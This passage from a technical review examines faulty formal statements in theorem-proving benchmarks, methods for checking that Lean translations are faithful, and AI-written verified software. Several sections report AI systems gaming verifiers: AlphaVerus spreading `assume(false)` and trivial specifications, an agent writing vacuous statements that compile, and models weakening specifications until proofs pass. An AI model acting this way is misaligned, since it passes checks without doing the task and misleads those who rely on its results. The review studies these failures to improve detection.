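The overall score fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, and it would have fallen further if the repaired statements had not added five successes. The total can therefore change little even when many individual results are wrong.

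Simplification can also hide differences between provers. Of the 36 oversimplified problems in the other half of miniF2F, the older DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 26 and the stronger Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 31. On the corrected versions, they solved 7 and 19, respectively.

Ospanov and colleagues then tested the whole process from English to proof. An autoformalizer translated each problem, a prover worked on the translation, and people compared the resulting theorem with the problem. The best pair was Kimina's autoformalizer with Goedel-Prover-V2. Its test results under two scoring rules were:

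| Version of miniF2F | All accepted proofs | Excluding excessively simplified theorems | Share of accepted proofs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% | 37% |
| Corrected, simplified | 74.2% | 69.7% | 6% |
| Corrected, competition wording | 65.6% | 61.5% | 6% |

On the original problems, more than a third of the accepted proofs proved theorems much easier than the question. With the same pair throughout, the score rose from 49% to 70% after correction. The abstract gives the rise as 40% to 70%, but the 40% appears to be a different prover's score.

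Part of that rise probably comes from changes to the questions. The simplified corrected version often adds the answer to the English problem statement, so a translation that includes the answer no longer counts as a simplification. The competition version restores the original wording, and the pair still scored 12 points higher on it than before.

Misstated theorems affect tests of autoformalizers differently, because many of these tests compare a system's translation with the benchmark's own. Suppose one system translates 80% of ProofNet correctly and another 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the benchmark's. Only 44% of the benchmark's statements are faithful, so the two systems would correctly match it on about 36% and 27% of the problems, and the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to nine. A system that repeats the benchmark's mistakes gets credit for them. Auguste Poiroux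 raised this concern in a discussion with other Lean users (Rute, Poiroux and Meiburg, 2024). He agreed that it might be too late to correct ProofNet for provers, but thought correcting it was still worthwhile for autoformalization.

Poiroux and colleagues had by then begun correcting ProofNet by hand. In *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), they also labelled 3,752 machine translations of its problems and found that only 1,142 (30%) meant the same as the English, though this figure is not the accuracy of any one system. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, language models now draft the statements for most benchmarks, so reviewers may have a lot to correct. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran provers on the hand-corrected ProofNet, scores fell, which suggests that the weak statements had raised scores by more than the false ones had lowered them.

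### Audits of published proofs

A score can also be wrong because the scoring program accepts something that isn't a proof. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the search command `apply?` could insert a hidden `sorry`. Combined with another error, this made Lean drop the theorem without reporting a problem, so the kernel never checked it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench.

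In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu checked all 635 miniF2F proofs that the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B had released. None contained a `sorry` or used any axioms other than Lean's standard ones and those that trust its compiler. Eleven of the Kimina proofs relied on the compiler, as the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had. The DeepSeek proofs all used only the standard axioms, so the faulty miniF2F proof may no longer be in DeepSeek's release.

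The *ProofGate* audit also used a language model to score how closely each Lean statement resembled its English version. The model rated 15.2% of the DeepSeek test statements as mismatched, far below the share Ospanov and colleagues found by reading miniF2F. The 15.2% figure is within 1.2 percentage points of a figure from expert annotators in an earlier study, but two methods can produce similar rates while flagging different statements.

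The check was impossible for a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, because its "released proofs" for miniF2F were the benchmark's own statements, each still ending in `sorry`.

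## Methods for checking that a formal statement means what was intended, 2022–2026

Language models now translate mathematics into Lean much faster than people can read the results, and a translation that compiles often has the wrong meaning. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from ShadowBench, a test of 178 research-level statements. The best system produced Lean that compiled for 61.8% of the statements but had the right meaning for only 11.2%. Researchers have developed several ways to detect unfaithful translations, but most either reject many good translations or detect only certain kinds of mistake.

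### What Comparator leaves to other checks

Comparator, a Lean checker, confirms that a submission proves exactly the trusted statement. It does not check whether that statement means what was intended. It rejects even a harmless rewording, which is useful because an AI system that could reword the theorem might replace it with an easier one.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, separates checking a proof from checking that the formal statement represents the original problem. It uses Comparator to check whether an AI system has proved a given statement. Of the 68 statements, 50 come from a public library of formalized conjectures, and Epoch AI produced the other 18 by autoformalization. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the website where the problems appear, read each of those 18 to confirm that it represents the original problem.

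### Expert review

According to *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, the most reliable method available is to have people who know the proof assistant and its library read the formal statement. This takes a lot of time. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used AI agents to formalize most of a logic textbook. Their experts still spent about six person-months, worked through more than 600 issues, and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

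A few experts could not read larger projects closely. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-assisted formalization of parts of the classification of finite simple groups that reached 994,000 lines of Lean in about seven months. In a pilot study for that project, only six of ten translations were correct without review.

Experts also disagree about whether a translation is faithful. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had several AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. Three blinded reviewers judged translations of a sample of 59 statements, and each pair of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. Some disagreements were about whether a translation must state a property explicitly. Two reviewers rejected a theorem about a homomorphism because it didn't state that the function was a homomorphism,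 while the third accepted it because the function's type guarantees this. Reviewers also missed plain errors. In another sample, most of them accepted a translation that omitted the condition *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement is false.

A reviewer may also lack the context needed to judge whether a translation is faithful. One ProofNet exercise concerns a vector space *V* but doesn't specify whether its scalars are real or complex. Earlier in the textbook, the author explains that they may be either. ProofNet's translation covers only the complex case, and other experts later judged it unfaithful. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* to argue that nobody can judge such a translation from the exercise alone.

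### Back-translation

In *back-translation*, a language model turns the Lean statement back into English, and a person or another model compares the result with the original English. The rationale in *FMC* (2025) is that models translate out of Lean better than into it, and that comparing two English texts is fairly simple. *ASSESS* (2025) uses one model to translate and a second to decide whether the two problems are the same.

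The translating model must not see the original, since it could then repeat the original wording and hide the error. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) keeps it blind in this way and then has a judge answer two questions:

| Does the back-translation imply the original? | Does the original imply the back-translation? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Yes | No | Stronger than the original, but acceptable |
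| No | Either | Normally a failure |

The middle row allows for cases such as the linear-map exercise, whose Lean version was more general than the textbook's.

A fluent English translation of a formal statement can also hide the error. In the problem about the smallest *n* with 1/2 < *n*/9, the Lean inequality looks the same as the English one, but Lean rounds both fractions down. If a model translates it as "*n*/9 is greater than one half", it restores the intended meaning, so comparing the translation with the original problem reveals no error. A useful translation has to be literal enough to mention the rounding, even though it will sound odd.

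### Language-model judges

A model can also compare the English statement directly with the Lean one. FormalAlign, a trained scorer from 2025, does this using internal representations of the two texts. It returns a single score, which doesn't identify the faulty part of a statement. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, and Jana and colleagues both list FormalAlign among the standard tools.

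Zhang and colleagues used general-purpose models instead. Under their rule, a translation passes if it compiles and two models from different companies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both give it at least nine out of ten for faithfulness. On the sample of 59, the rule's result matched the human reviewers' majority verdict in 54 cases (91.5%, 95% interval 81.6% to 96.3%). The result from LeanScorer, an earlier judge, matched it in 45.

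The rule's acceptances are more reliable than its rejections. The reviewers confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections. Six of the 13 rejected translations had failed to compile. The models rejected the other seven, and the reviewers judged only four of those to be wrong.

Across all the systems, Gemini approved 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 approved, so the second model added little. Zhang and colleagues point out that this agreement is not independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

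GPT-5.2 then graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and rejected 54 that had compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed those 54, so Claude Opus 5.5 was partly checking its own work. The review classed only four as translation errors and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, which had given two nearly identical translations scores of 10 and 2. The same review process had missed about one in six errors in earlier translations that people had also judged.

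A judge doesn't have to get worse for this to happen. Suppose that a share *e* of the compiling translations is unfaithful, and that the judge accepts a fraction *m* of the unfaithful ones and rejects a fraction *f* of the faithful ones. The share of its rejections that are justified is

*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*).

With *m* and *f* both at 10%, the results are:

| Unfaithful translations | Rejections that are justified | Acceptances that are wrong |
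|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |

As translators improve, a judge's acceptances become more trustworthy, but its rejections become very weak evidence of an error. People who only need statements they can rely on can therefore keep using an older judge, although they will throw away good translations. Anyone trying to find the remaining errors will spend most of their time on false alarms.

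These figures depend on the translator not working to satisfy the check. When Zhang and colleagues let an AI agent see Lean's error messages and try again, the share of statements that compiled rose by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points were translations that their judges rejected. In one case, a textbook theorem required a function to send every loop in a region to a loop that can shrink to a point. The agent's version required only that some shrinkable loop exist at the image point, which is always true because a loop that stays at that point qualifies. The condition no longer depended on the original loop, so a vacuity check of the kind used on hardware properties could have caught the error. The judges caught it, and each gave the translation a score of four.

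Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) warn in *SemantEq* that a translation system trained with a judge's verdicts as its reward will learn to produce unfaithful statements if the judge accepts them.

### Clause-by-clause judgements

An overall score makes it easy to miss one lost hypothesis in a long statement. Hirtz and colleagues have their judge break the English into components and check the Lean for missing, wrong or extra ones. The judge therefore has to check the English against the Lean for lost conditions, and the Lean against the English for added ones, which can make a theorem vacuous. A missing component is not a mistake if a type already covers it, as when the English specifies that *n* is not negative and the Lean declares *n* a natural number.

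For their final scores, Hirtz and colleagues used a separate judge, a single model that had to approve a translation in all four votes. Repeated votes should catch mistakes that the model makes only occasionally. They are less likely to help when it misreads the same Lean definition each time. Similarly, extra judgements added almost nothing for the mathematics problems in Iyengar's data.

FaithAlign, a benchmark by Feng, Mao and colleagues, tests how well models compare English statements with Lean statements phrase by phrase. It contains 460 pairs, together with the definitions and assumptions needed to interpret them. Four experts spent about eight person-months linking each phrase of the English to the matching part of the Lean, or to nothing if no match existed, and labelling each link faithful or unfaithful. A model has to reproduce both the links and the labels.

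GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models at finding defects, with an F1 score of 47.8%. F1 combines the share of reported defects that are real with the share of real defects that the model reports. In this test, a model gets only partial credit for marking roughly the right words. Astra found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty statements, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. It often failed when the defect depended on a definition or convention given outside the statement.

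A model can correctly flag a statement as wrong but mark the wrong phrase, so the score does not measure how often Astra accepts bad statements. Links other than the experts' can also be reasonable. After a second annotator revised the experts' links, the final versions overlapped 81.9% with the originals. Even so, a person who repairs the first defect a model reports should not assume it was the only one.

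In a second test, Feng, Mao and colleagues removed the surrounding context. Without it, nobody could tell whether the translation was faithful in 85 of the 146 pairs, because the English had more than one reasonable reading. The best model identified only 28.2% of these 85 pairs as ambiguous. For most of the others, it gave a definite answer that the text couldn't support.

### Trying to refute the statement

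A prover can show that a formal statement is false or has contradictory hypotheses without using the English version. One textbook theorem says that if a non-empty set of real matrices of a fixed size contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each, then it contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so in Lean the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but does not contain the identity.

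Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, GPT-5.2 gave it 6, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. A formal proof of the counterexample would have resolved the disagreement.

Feng, Pu and colleagues used such attacks in their work on the logic textbook. Before proving results that depended on a new declaration, their agents tried to prove its negation or to find an absurd object that satisfied it, much like Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program. If an attack succeeded, the agents repaired the statement and then checked that the new version wasn't stronger than the book's.

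One serious error passed the earlier checks. The book has a rule that allows a reader who has proved something about an arbitrary *y* to conclude it for every *x*. The agent left out the condition that *y* must be arbitrary, which appears at the very end of a long definition. Without that condition, the Lean version of the rule would turn "if *y* is even, then *y* is even" into "if *y* is even, then every number is even". Lean accepted the definition. Later an agent tried repeatedly to prove a theorem about the rule and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, until a human expert traced the failure to the missing condition.

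A successful refutation is therefore conclusive, but a failed one is only weak evidence, as the low detection rate in *ProofPatch* showed. Failure to *prove* the statement is also ambiguous because, as Nie and colleagues note, it may come from a mistranslation, a missing lemma or an error in the original source.

### Two answers where there should be one

Many problems ask for a number and have only one correct answer. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this fact to test formal statements without a judge in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*. They put a blank in the formal statement where the answer belongs and try several values in it. If Lean accepts proofs for two different values, the statement is unfaithful.

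In one problem, children share 12 candies and each gets four, so the correct answer is 3 children. The formal version required only that the answer divide 12, so a prover could prove it for 6 as well as 3.

Ordinary provers stop at the first answer that works, so Lin and colleagues trained theirs by giving a reward of 1 for proving one answer and 2 for a single proof that covers at least two. Their small prover flagged more faulty statements (2.7%) than Leanstral 1.5 (1.9%), a much larger model without this training.

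The test covered statements that three openly available systems had produced from 626 competition problems. The provers found at least one provable answer for 46% of the statements and two for 5.4%, so about one in eight of the statements they could prove was faulty. Additional runs raised the number with two provable answers to 225, or 6.1% of the statements. The test flagged 1.8% of the problems when the stronger model GPT-5.6 Sol translated them.

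Lin and colleagues also gave the 225 flagged statements to two model judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. They agreed that 187 were unfaithful and that 17 (7.6%) were faithful. When told that Lean had accepted two answers for each of the 17, both judges reclassified all of them as unfaithful. This change is not independent evidence, because the question implied the answer, but the two proofs are enough to show that each statement is unfaithful.

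The 6.1% figure is a minimum because a faulty statement can still have exactly one provable answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, and because the prover may miss a second answer that exists. The method also can't be used on theorems that don't ask for an answer, which rules out most research mathematics.

### Why any two theorems imply each other

Another method is to compare the formal statement with a second one, which may be a trusted reference, such as an expert's version, or an independent translation of the same English. The natural test is whether each statement implies the other.

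But this test accepts any two theorems as equivalent. Suppose *P* is "5 is prime" and *Q* is "the square root of 2 is irrational". An implication is true whenever its second half is true, so a prover can prove *P* → *Q* by proving *Q* from Mathlib without using *P*. It can prove *Q* → *P* in the same way. Two false statements also imply each other, because anything follows from a falsehood. A prover that can prove more theorems will therefore accept more unrelated pairs. The two questions used in back-translation have the same weakness if a judge takes "imply" literally.

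Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 104 pairs of statements that differed in meaning and asked it to prove that each statement in a pair implied the other. Two of their four prompts asked only for proofs that compile, and under those the model succeeded for 43 and 45 of the pairs.

Lean has a much stricter notion, *definitional equality*, which it checks by unfolding definitions and computing. By this standard, 1 + 1 = 2 is the same statement as 2 = 2, but *x* + *y* = *z* is different from *y* + *x* = *z*. A test based on definitional equality would reject most harmless rewordings.

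### BEq and its successors

*Bidirectional extended definitional equivalence*, or BEq, is a compromise from 2025. As *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) defines it, two statements match if a proof can derive each from the other using only steps that preserve meaning. To test whether *P* yields *Q*, BEq works as follows:

1. Add *P* to Lean as a theorem without a proof.
2. Run `exact?`, a command that searches the library and the available hypotheses for one result that proves *Q*.
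3. If that fails, have a language model write a proof with only eleven permitted commands.
4. Accept the proof only if it mentions *P* by name.

The test then runs in the other direction. A version called BEq+ replaces the language model with a fixed list of strategies, which makes the results reproducible. ProofNetVerif is a set of machine translations that Poiroux and colleagues labelled by hand. On this set, BEq+ recognized 48.3% of the correct translations, compared with 30.9% for a version limited to `exact?`.

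A proof can mention *P* without needing it, so requiring the name doesn't fully solve the problem. Li and colleagues' method, SemantEq, examines the finished proof instead of the commands that produced it. It allows one statement to turn into another only by four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic, for example by changing the order of two conditions;
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library;
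- changing the variables;
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one of its conclusions.

A chain of such steps must lead from each statement to the other, and *P* must contribute to the result. The program SemantEq-Eval searches for these chains without a language model.

The table shows each test's precision, the share of accepted pairs that really match, and its *recall*, the share of matching pairs that it accepts. The first two rows are from *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), and the others are from Li and colleagues:

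| Test | Statements | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq | miniF2F | 98% | 47% |
| BEq | ProofNet | 100% | 16% |
| BEq+ | ProofNetVerif, original labels | 97% | 49% |
| SemantEq-Eval | ProofNetVerif, original labels | 100% | 51% |
| BEq+ | ProofNetVerif, revised labels | 96% | 62% |
| SemantEq-Eval | ProofNetVerif, revised labels | 100% | 66% |

BEq's perfect precision on ProofNet is based on only eight acceptances. In every row, the test rejects at least a third of the matching pairs. Scoring an autoformalizer with one of these tests would greatly underestimate its accuracy, and training on the score would discourage valid rewordings.

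The revised labels deserve some caution. Li and colleagues changed 102 of the 471 labels that had marked a pair as matching, and they reviewed 88 of those 102 pairs because their own tools had not accepted them. Removing such pairs from the matching set was bound to raise the tools' recall. However, a person made every final decision, and SemantEq-Eval was also ahead under the original labels, though only by a few points.

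They also assembled 100 pairs that don't match. BEq+ accepted 54 of them, and SemantEq-Eval accepted none. The set included all ten of BEq+'s known mistakes on the test data, and half the pairs were constructed from statements that are easy to prove, so the result doesn't estimate how often BEq+ is wrong in ordinary use.

Longer searches barely reduce the false rejections. With almost nine times as much computing time, SemantEq-Eval accepted at most three more of the 407 matching pairs. Many of the pairs it still rejected require constructing a new object or proving a connection that Mathlib doesn't contain, neither of which the search is allowed to do. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs and used a separate program to audit them, recall rose to 81%, and the program still accepted none of the 104 non-matching pairs.

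Even this check does not guarantee that two accepted statements mean the same thing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a library theorem with the right hypotheses could connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent. They treat acceptance as evidence of a faithful rewording, not proof. A translation that repeats a mistake in the reference also passes.

### When two translators share a mistake

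Without a trusted reference, people can have two AI systems independently translate the same English statement and test whether the results match. A match is weaker evidence of a correct translation if the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each system is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent and both are wrong, suppose that the two wrong statements match one time in ten. Both systems are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. They are wrong in the same way with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.4%. When the statements match, the chance that they are wrong is

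0.4 / (64 + 0.4) ≈ 0.6%.

Now suppose that half of each system's errors are common to both. On 10% of the theorems, both systems make the same mistake. On the other 90%, each is wrong independently with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, so that its overall error rate is still 20%. Both are right on 71.1% of all theorems, and independent errors match on 0.1%. The chance that matching statements are wrong is then

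(10 + 0.1) / (71.1 + 10 + 0.1) ≈ 12%.

Other values give the following results:

| Errors common to both systems | How often the statements match | Chance that matching statements are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0.6% |
| A tenth | 68% | 3.4% |
| Half | 81% | 12% |
| All | 100% | 20% |

Even a small overlap in the systems' errors removes most of the benefit of comparing them. Systems that share more errors also match more often, so frequent agreement alone is not reassuring. Adding a third system with the same common errors doesn't help. If half the errors are common to all three, a three-way match is wrong about 14% of the time, because the third system's output sometimes differs from the other two when they are correct but never when they make a shared mistake.

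Systems from different companies can make the same error for the same reason. Both may have learned from the same Lean code, or both may mishandle natural-number subtraction, which stops at zero in Lean. The original English may also be unclear or wrong. Two accurate translations of ProverBench's false claim about fractions close to −2 would match, and both would be false.

The equivalence test may increase the chance of error. Zhang and colleagues applied BEq to 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted. It confirmed all 46 pairs that were written the same way but only 67 of the 137 that were written differently. Systems that share a mistake may well write it the same way, whereas correct translations can vary. If the test confirmed every pair that shared a mistake but only half of the other matching pairs, the chance of error would rise from 12% to 22%.

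## AI-written software proved against weak specifications, 2023–2026

A language model can now write a specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, all from a few sentences of English. If the proof fails, the model can correct the program or weaken the specification until the program passes, and the verifier accepts the result either way. De Millo and colleagues wanted programs and specifications to have independent origins, but here the same model writes both.

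### Finding the largest number

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, use the example of a function that returns the largest number in an array. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, a *precondition* (`requires`) states what the program may assume about its input, and a *postcondition* (`ensures`) states what must be true of its output. A careless specification, with a program that satisfies it, might be:

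```dafny
method maxArray(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
{
  m := a[0];
}
```

The postcondition requires only that *m* occur somewhere in the array, so the program can return the first number without looking at the others. The full specification has a second clause:

```dafny
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
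```

Now *m* must also be at least as large as every number in the array, and only the maximum satisfies both clauses. The second clause alone would be too weak, since a program could satisfy it by returning the sum of the numbers' absolute values.

A specification is *sound* if it accepts every correct program and *complete* if it rejects every wrong one. In the notation used for sorting, soundness means *S* contains *I*, and completeness means *I* contains *S*. The careless specification is sound but not complete.

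Nobody can try every program, so researchers estimate both properties from examples:

| Input | Output | Correct? | First clause only | Both clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [3, 1, 2] | 4 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |

A specification is unsound if it rejects a correct output and incomplete if it accepts a wrong one. Testing the wrong output 4 doesn't reveal the missing clause, so the estimate of completeness depends on which wrong outputs the tester tries.

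A tester can also change the program and rerun the verifier, as in mutation coverage for hardware. If the program keeps the smaller of two numbers instead of the larger, it returns the minimum, which still satisfies the first clause. However, a good specification should accept changes that leave the program correct, such as replacing ">" with "≥" in the comparison, which doesn't affect the maximum.

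*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) observes that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what the user intended. It proposes symbolic tests of the specification as a simple measure of its quality, though someone still has to know the right answers. In 2022, Lahiri and several colleagues proposed an interactive method that uses tests to formalize what a user wants. This seems sensible, because a user who can't read a postcondition can still recognize a wrong output for a given input. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes the problem in its subtitle as a grand challenge for reliable coding with AI agents.

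### Rebuilding each part from the others

Clover checks whether a program, its specification and an English description agree. Dafny first checks that the program satisfies the specification. In five further checks, GPT-4 is given only one of the three parts and rebuilds another from it, and Clover compares the result with the original. For example, given the careless specification, GPT-4 might write a program that returns the first number. Its output on [1, 3, 2] would differ from the real program's, exposing the missing clause.

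Clover compares two programs by running them on five inputs. It compares two specifications by trying to prove them equivalent in Dafny, and it uses GPT-4 to compare the English descriptions.

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and four damaged versions of each. Clover accepted none of the 240 damaged versions, all of which Dafny alone would have accepted. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs with one attempt at each check, and 52 when one success in ten attempts was enough.

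The check designed to detect incomplete specifications missed most of them. In one group of 60 test cases, the researchers had weakened only the specification. GPT-4 rebuilt the program from the specification, and the check rejected 26 cases when GPT-4 had one attempt and 16 when it had ten. GPT-4 probably recognized the task from what remained of the specification and wrote the usual program. A different check, in which GPT-4 rebuilt the specification from the English description and Dafny compared the two versions, rejected all 60.

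That second check works only if the English description is right. When the researchers weakened the English to match the specification, the check rejected only 30 of 60 examples with ten attempts, although no example passed all six checks. If the program, specification and English all describe the same wrong task, Clover can't detect the error because it looks for disagreements among them.

GPT-4 also wrote both programs and specifications from the English descriptions. Its first answer was correct for 24 of 60 tasks, and at least one of 20 answers was correct for 41. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of those 41 and never accepted a wrong one. The programs were small, single functions, and each description had to determine exactly one output for every input.

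Clover rejected nine of the 33 Dafny programs it could handle from an outside collection. Six of the nine were faulty: five had descriptions that contradicted their preconditions, and one had a postcondition that was too weak.

### A system that learned from its own loopholes

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes a system that uses the language model Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs into Verus, a language for verifying Rust code. Translations that pass verification become examples in later prompts. The model also translates the specifications, so a program with a weak specification can pass and become an example too.

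AlphaVerus has three filters to prevent this. The first searches for known loopholes, such as `assume(false)`, a debugging statement that makes the verifier accept any program. In the second, a language model compares the translation with the original. In the third, a model tries to satisfy the specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array, and the system discards the translation if any of 32 attempts passes. The third filter automates Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program test by having a model, rather than a person, come up with the absurd program.

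Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the system on 100 programs without the filters. At first the model used `assume(false)` in one program, but that program became a prompt example, and soon every program contained the statement. After the researchers closed that loophole, the model produced trivial specifications and found rarer debugging statements, including one that permits infinite loops. Choosing prompt examples by whether they passed was enough to produce this behaviour without retraining the model.

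With the filters on, AlphaVerus translated about 45% of 562 Dafny programs. With these translations as examples and a search that repairs failed attempts, the same model wrote verified code for 32.9% of 85 test functions, up from 11.8%. People wrote the specifications for these functions, so the improvement doesn't show whether the filters removed every weak specification from the translations.

### Testing generated specifications

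*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models write specifications, using 189 programming tasks in Lean. Each task comes with a reference specification that at least two of the researchers reviewed. An evaluator first tries to prove that the model's specification matches the reference. If it can't, it tests the specification on correct cases and on wrong ones made by altering them, typically five correct and 12 wrong per task.

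In one task, the program removes the number at position *k* from an array. Lean counts positions from zero, so the right precondition is that *k* is less than the array's size. If a model writes "less than the size minus one", the stricter precondition makes the specification as a whole weaker, because the program no longer has to work for the last position. If the model writes "less than the size plus one", the program must also handle a position that doesn't exist.

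The best model Ye and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but a sound and complete specification for only 52.3%. It proved programs correct in 4.9% of cases. Ye and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the other way round, but the 52.3% requires both. The specification score may be too high, since a specification can reject all 12 wrong test cases and still accept other wrong ones.

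The vericoding benchmark, from Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues' *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), avoids this problem by supplying the specification and having the model write the program and the proof in Dafny, Verus or Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the benchmark as its main broad test of verified code generation. A high score shows that a model can satisfy the specifications it receives, whether or not they are right.

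### Errors in CLEVER's reference specifications

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test with 161 tasks. The model must write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It must then write a program and prove that the program satisfies the reference. People wrote the references, spending about 25 minutes on each and another 15 reviewing it. The best systems completed only one of the 161 tasks.

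In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three newer AI agents on the benchmark, and the best completed 59 tasks. They also judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be wrong, and Thakur and colleagues accepted all of these findings. Earlier automatic tests by another group had flagged only 18 tasks.

In 48 of the 80, the error came from how someone had written the condition in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 tasks, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". Suppose a function should return the largest number if the array is not empty. If the specification is "the array is not empty *and* the result is its largest number", no program can satisfy it for an empty array. The respondent whose formula accepted a parked car made the opposite mistake.

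Many of the flawed references could still be satisfied, and the agents proved programs correct against them:

| Model | Programs proved against the reference | With a flawed reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 104 | 34 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 105 | 33 | 31% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77 | 24 | 31% |

About a third of the successful proofs therefore used a flawed specification. Some of those programs may still do what the English description requires, but the proofs don't show that they do. The agents succeeded more often when the error made the specification weaker. Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the flawed references, so Sosso and colleagues found most of them by comparing the references with the agents' own specifications.

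That comparison has weaknesses too. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy them, so any two that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences. An English description can also have more than one reasonable reading, so a specification may differ from the reference without being wrong. In 13 tasks, the reference was sound but none of Claude's specifications matched it. Claude wrote 290 specifications for 105 tasks, several for each, and only 15 were equivalent to the reference.

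Claude's own specifications were much better than its official score suggests. On the first run, 147 of 161 were valid readings of the English, and the number rose to 157 when Claude was given written guidelines and example cases. Most of the errors were missing constraints. Claude itself judged which readings were valid, although the researchers inspected its work and found it reliable.

The agents also wrote their own specifications and proved programs correct against them. Sosso and colleagues excluded four tasks with other defects, including two that depend on unsolved mathematical problems. Claude produced both a valid specification and a proved program for 96.2% of the remaining 157 tasks, GPT-5.4 for 90.4% and Kimi for 75.2%. Compared with o3's 52.3%, these figures suggest that models have become much better at writing specifications for small functions, although the benchmarks and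 judges differ.

### Bugs found by outside testers in 2026

The attack on lean-zip, the AI-written compression library, exposed both bugs through the unverified code that reads archive files. A 156-byte archive can list a file's size as several exabytes. The `unzip` program compares the listed size with the real one, but lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

A claimed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes also triggers the bug in Lean's runtime. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, and the total overflows 64 bits and wraps around to 23. The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes, although the program may then read far more data into that space. According to kirancodes.me, a fix for Lean was pending.

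The other main case of 2026 concerned libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, which critics' posts call CE Labs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code and four in formal specifications and proofs. The following table includes the lean-zip cases and a selection of Kobeissi's:

| Software | Bug | Kind |
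|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | Trusts the size claimed in an archive | Unverified component |
| Lean | Reserves too little memory for a huge array | Flaw in the runtime |
| libcrux | Uses the wrong byte order on some platforms | Unverified component |
| hpke-rs | Lets a message counter return to zero | Unverified component |
| libcrux | Rounds incorrectly in the formal definition of decompression | Wrong specification |
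| libcrux | Omits a step from the formal definition of encryption | Wrong specification |
| libcrux | Misdefines a multiplication used in proofs about processor instructions | Wrong specification |
| libcrux | Relies on a false lemma in a proof that the build doesn't check | Unverified component |

Kobeissi counts the false lemma among the bugs in verified code, but nobody had verified the proof that contains it. The byte-order bug caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The counter bug can make hpke-rs encrypt two messages with the same key and nonce, as in the attack on WPA2.

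The decompression error is in the specification for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is designed to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers to *d* bits. To decompress a value *y*, it rounds 3329*y*/2ᵈ to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before dividing and rounding down:

⌊(3329*y* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

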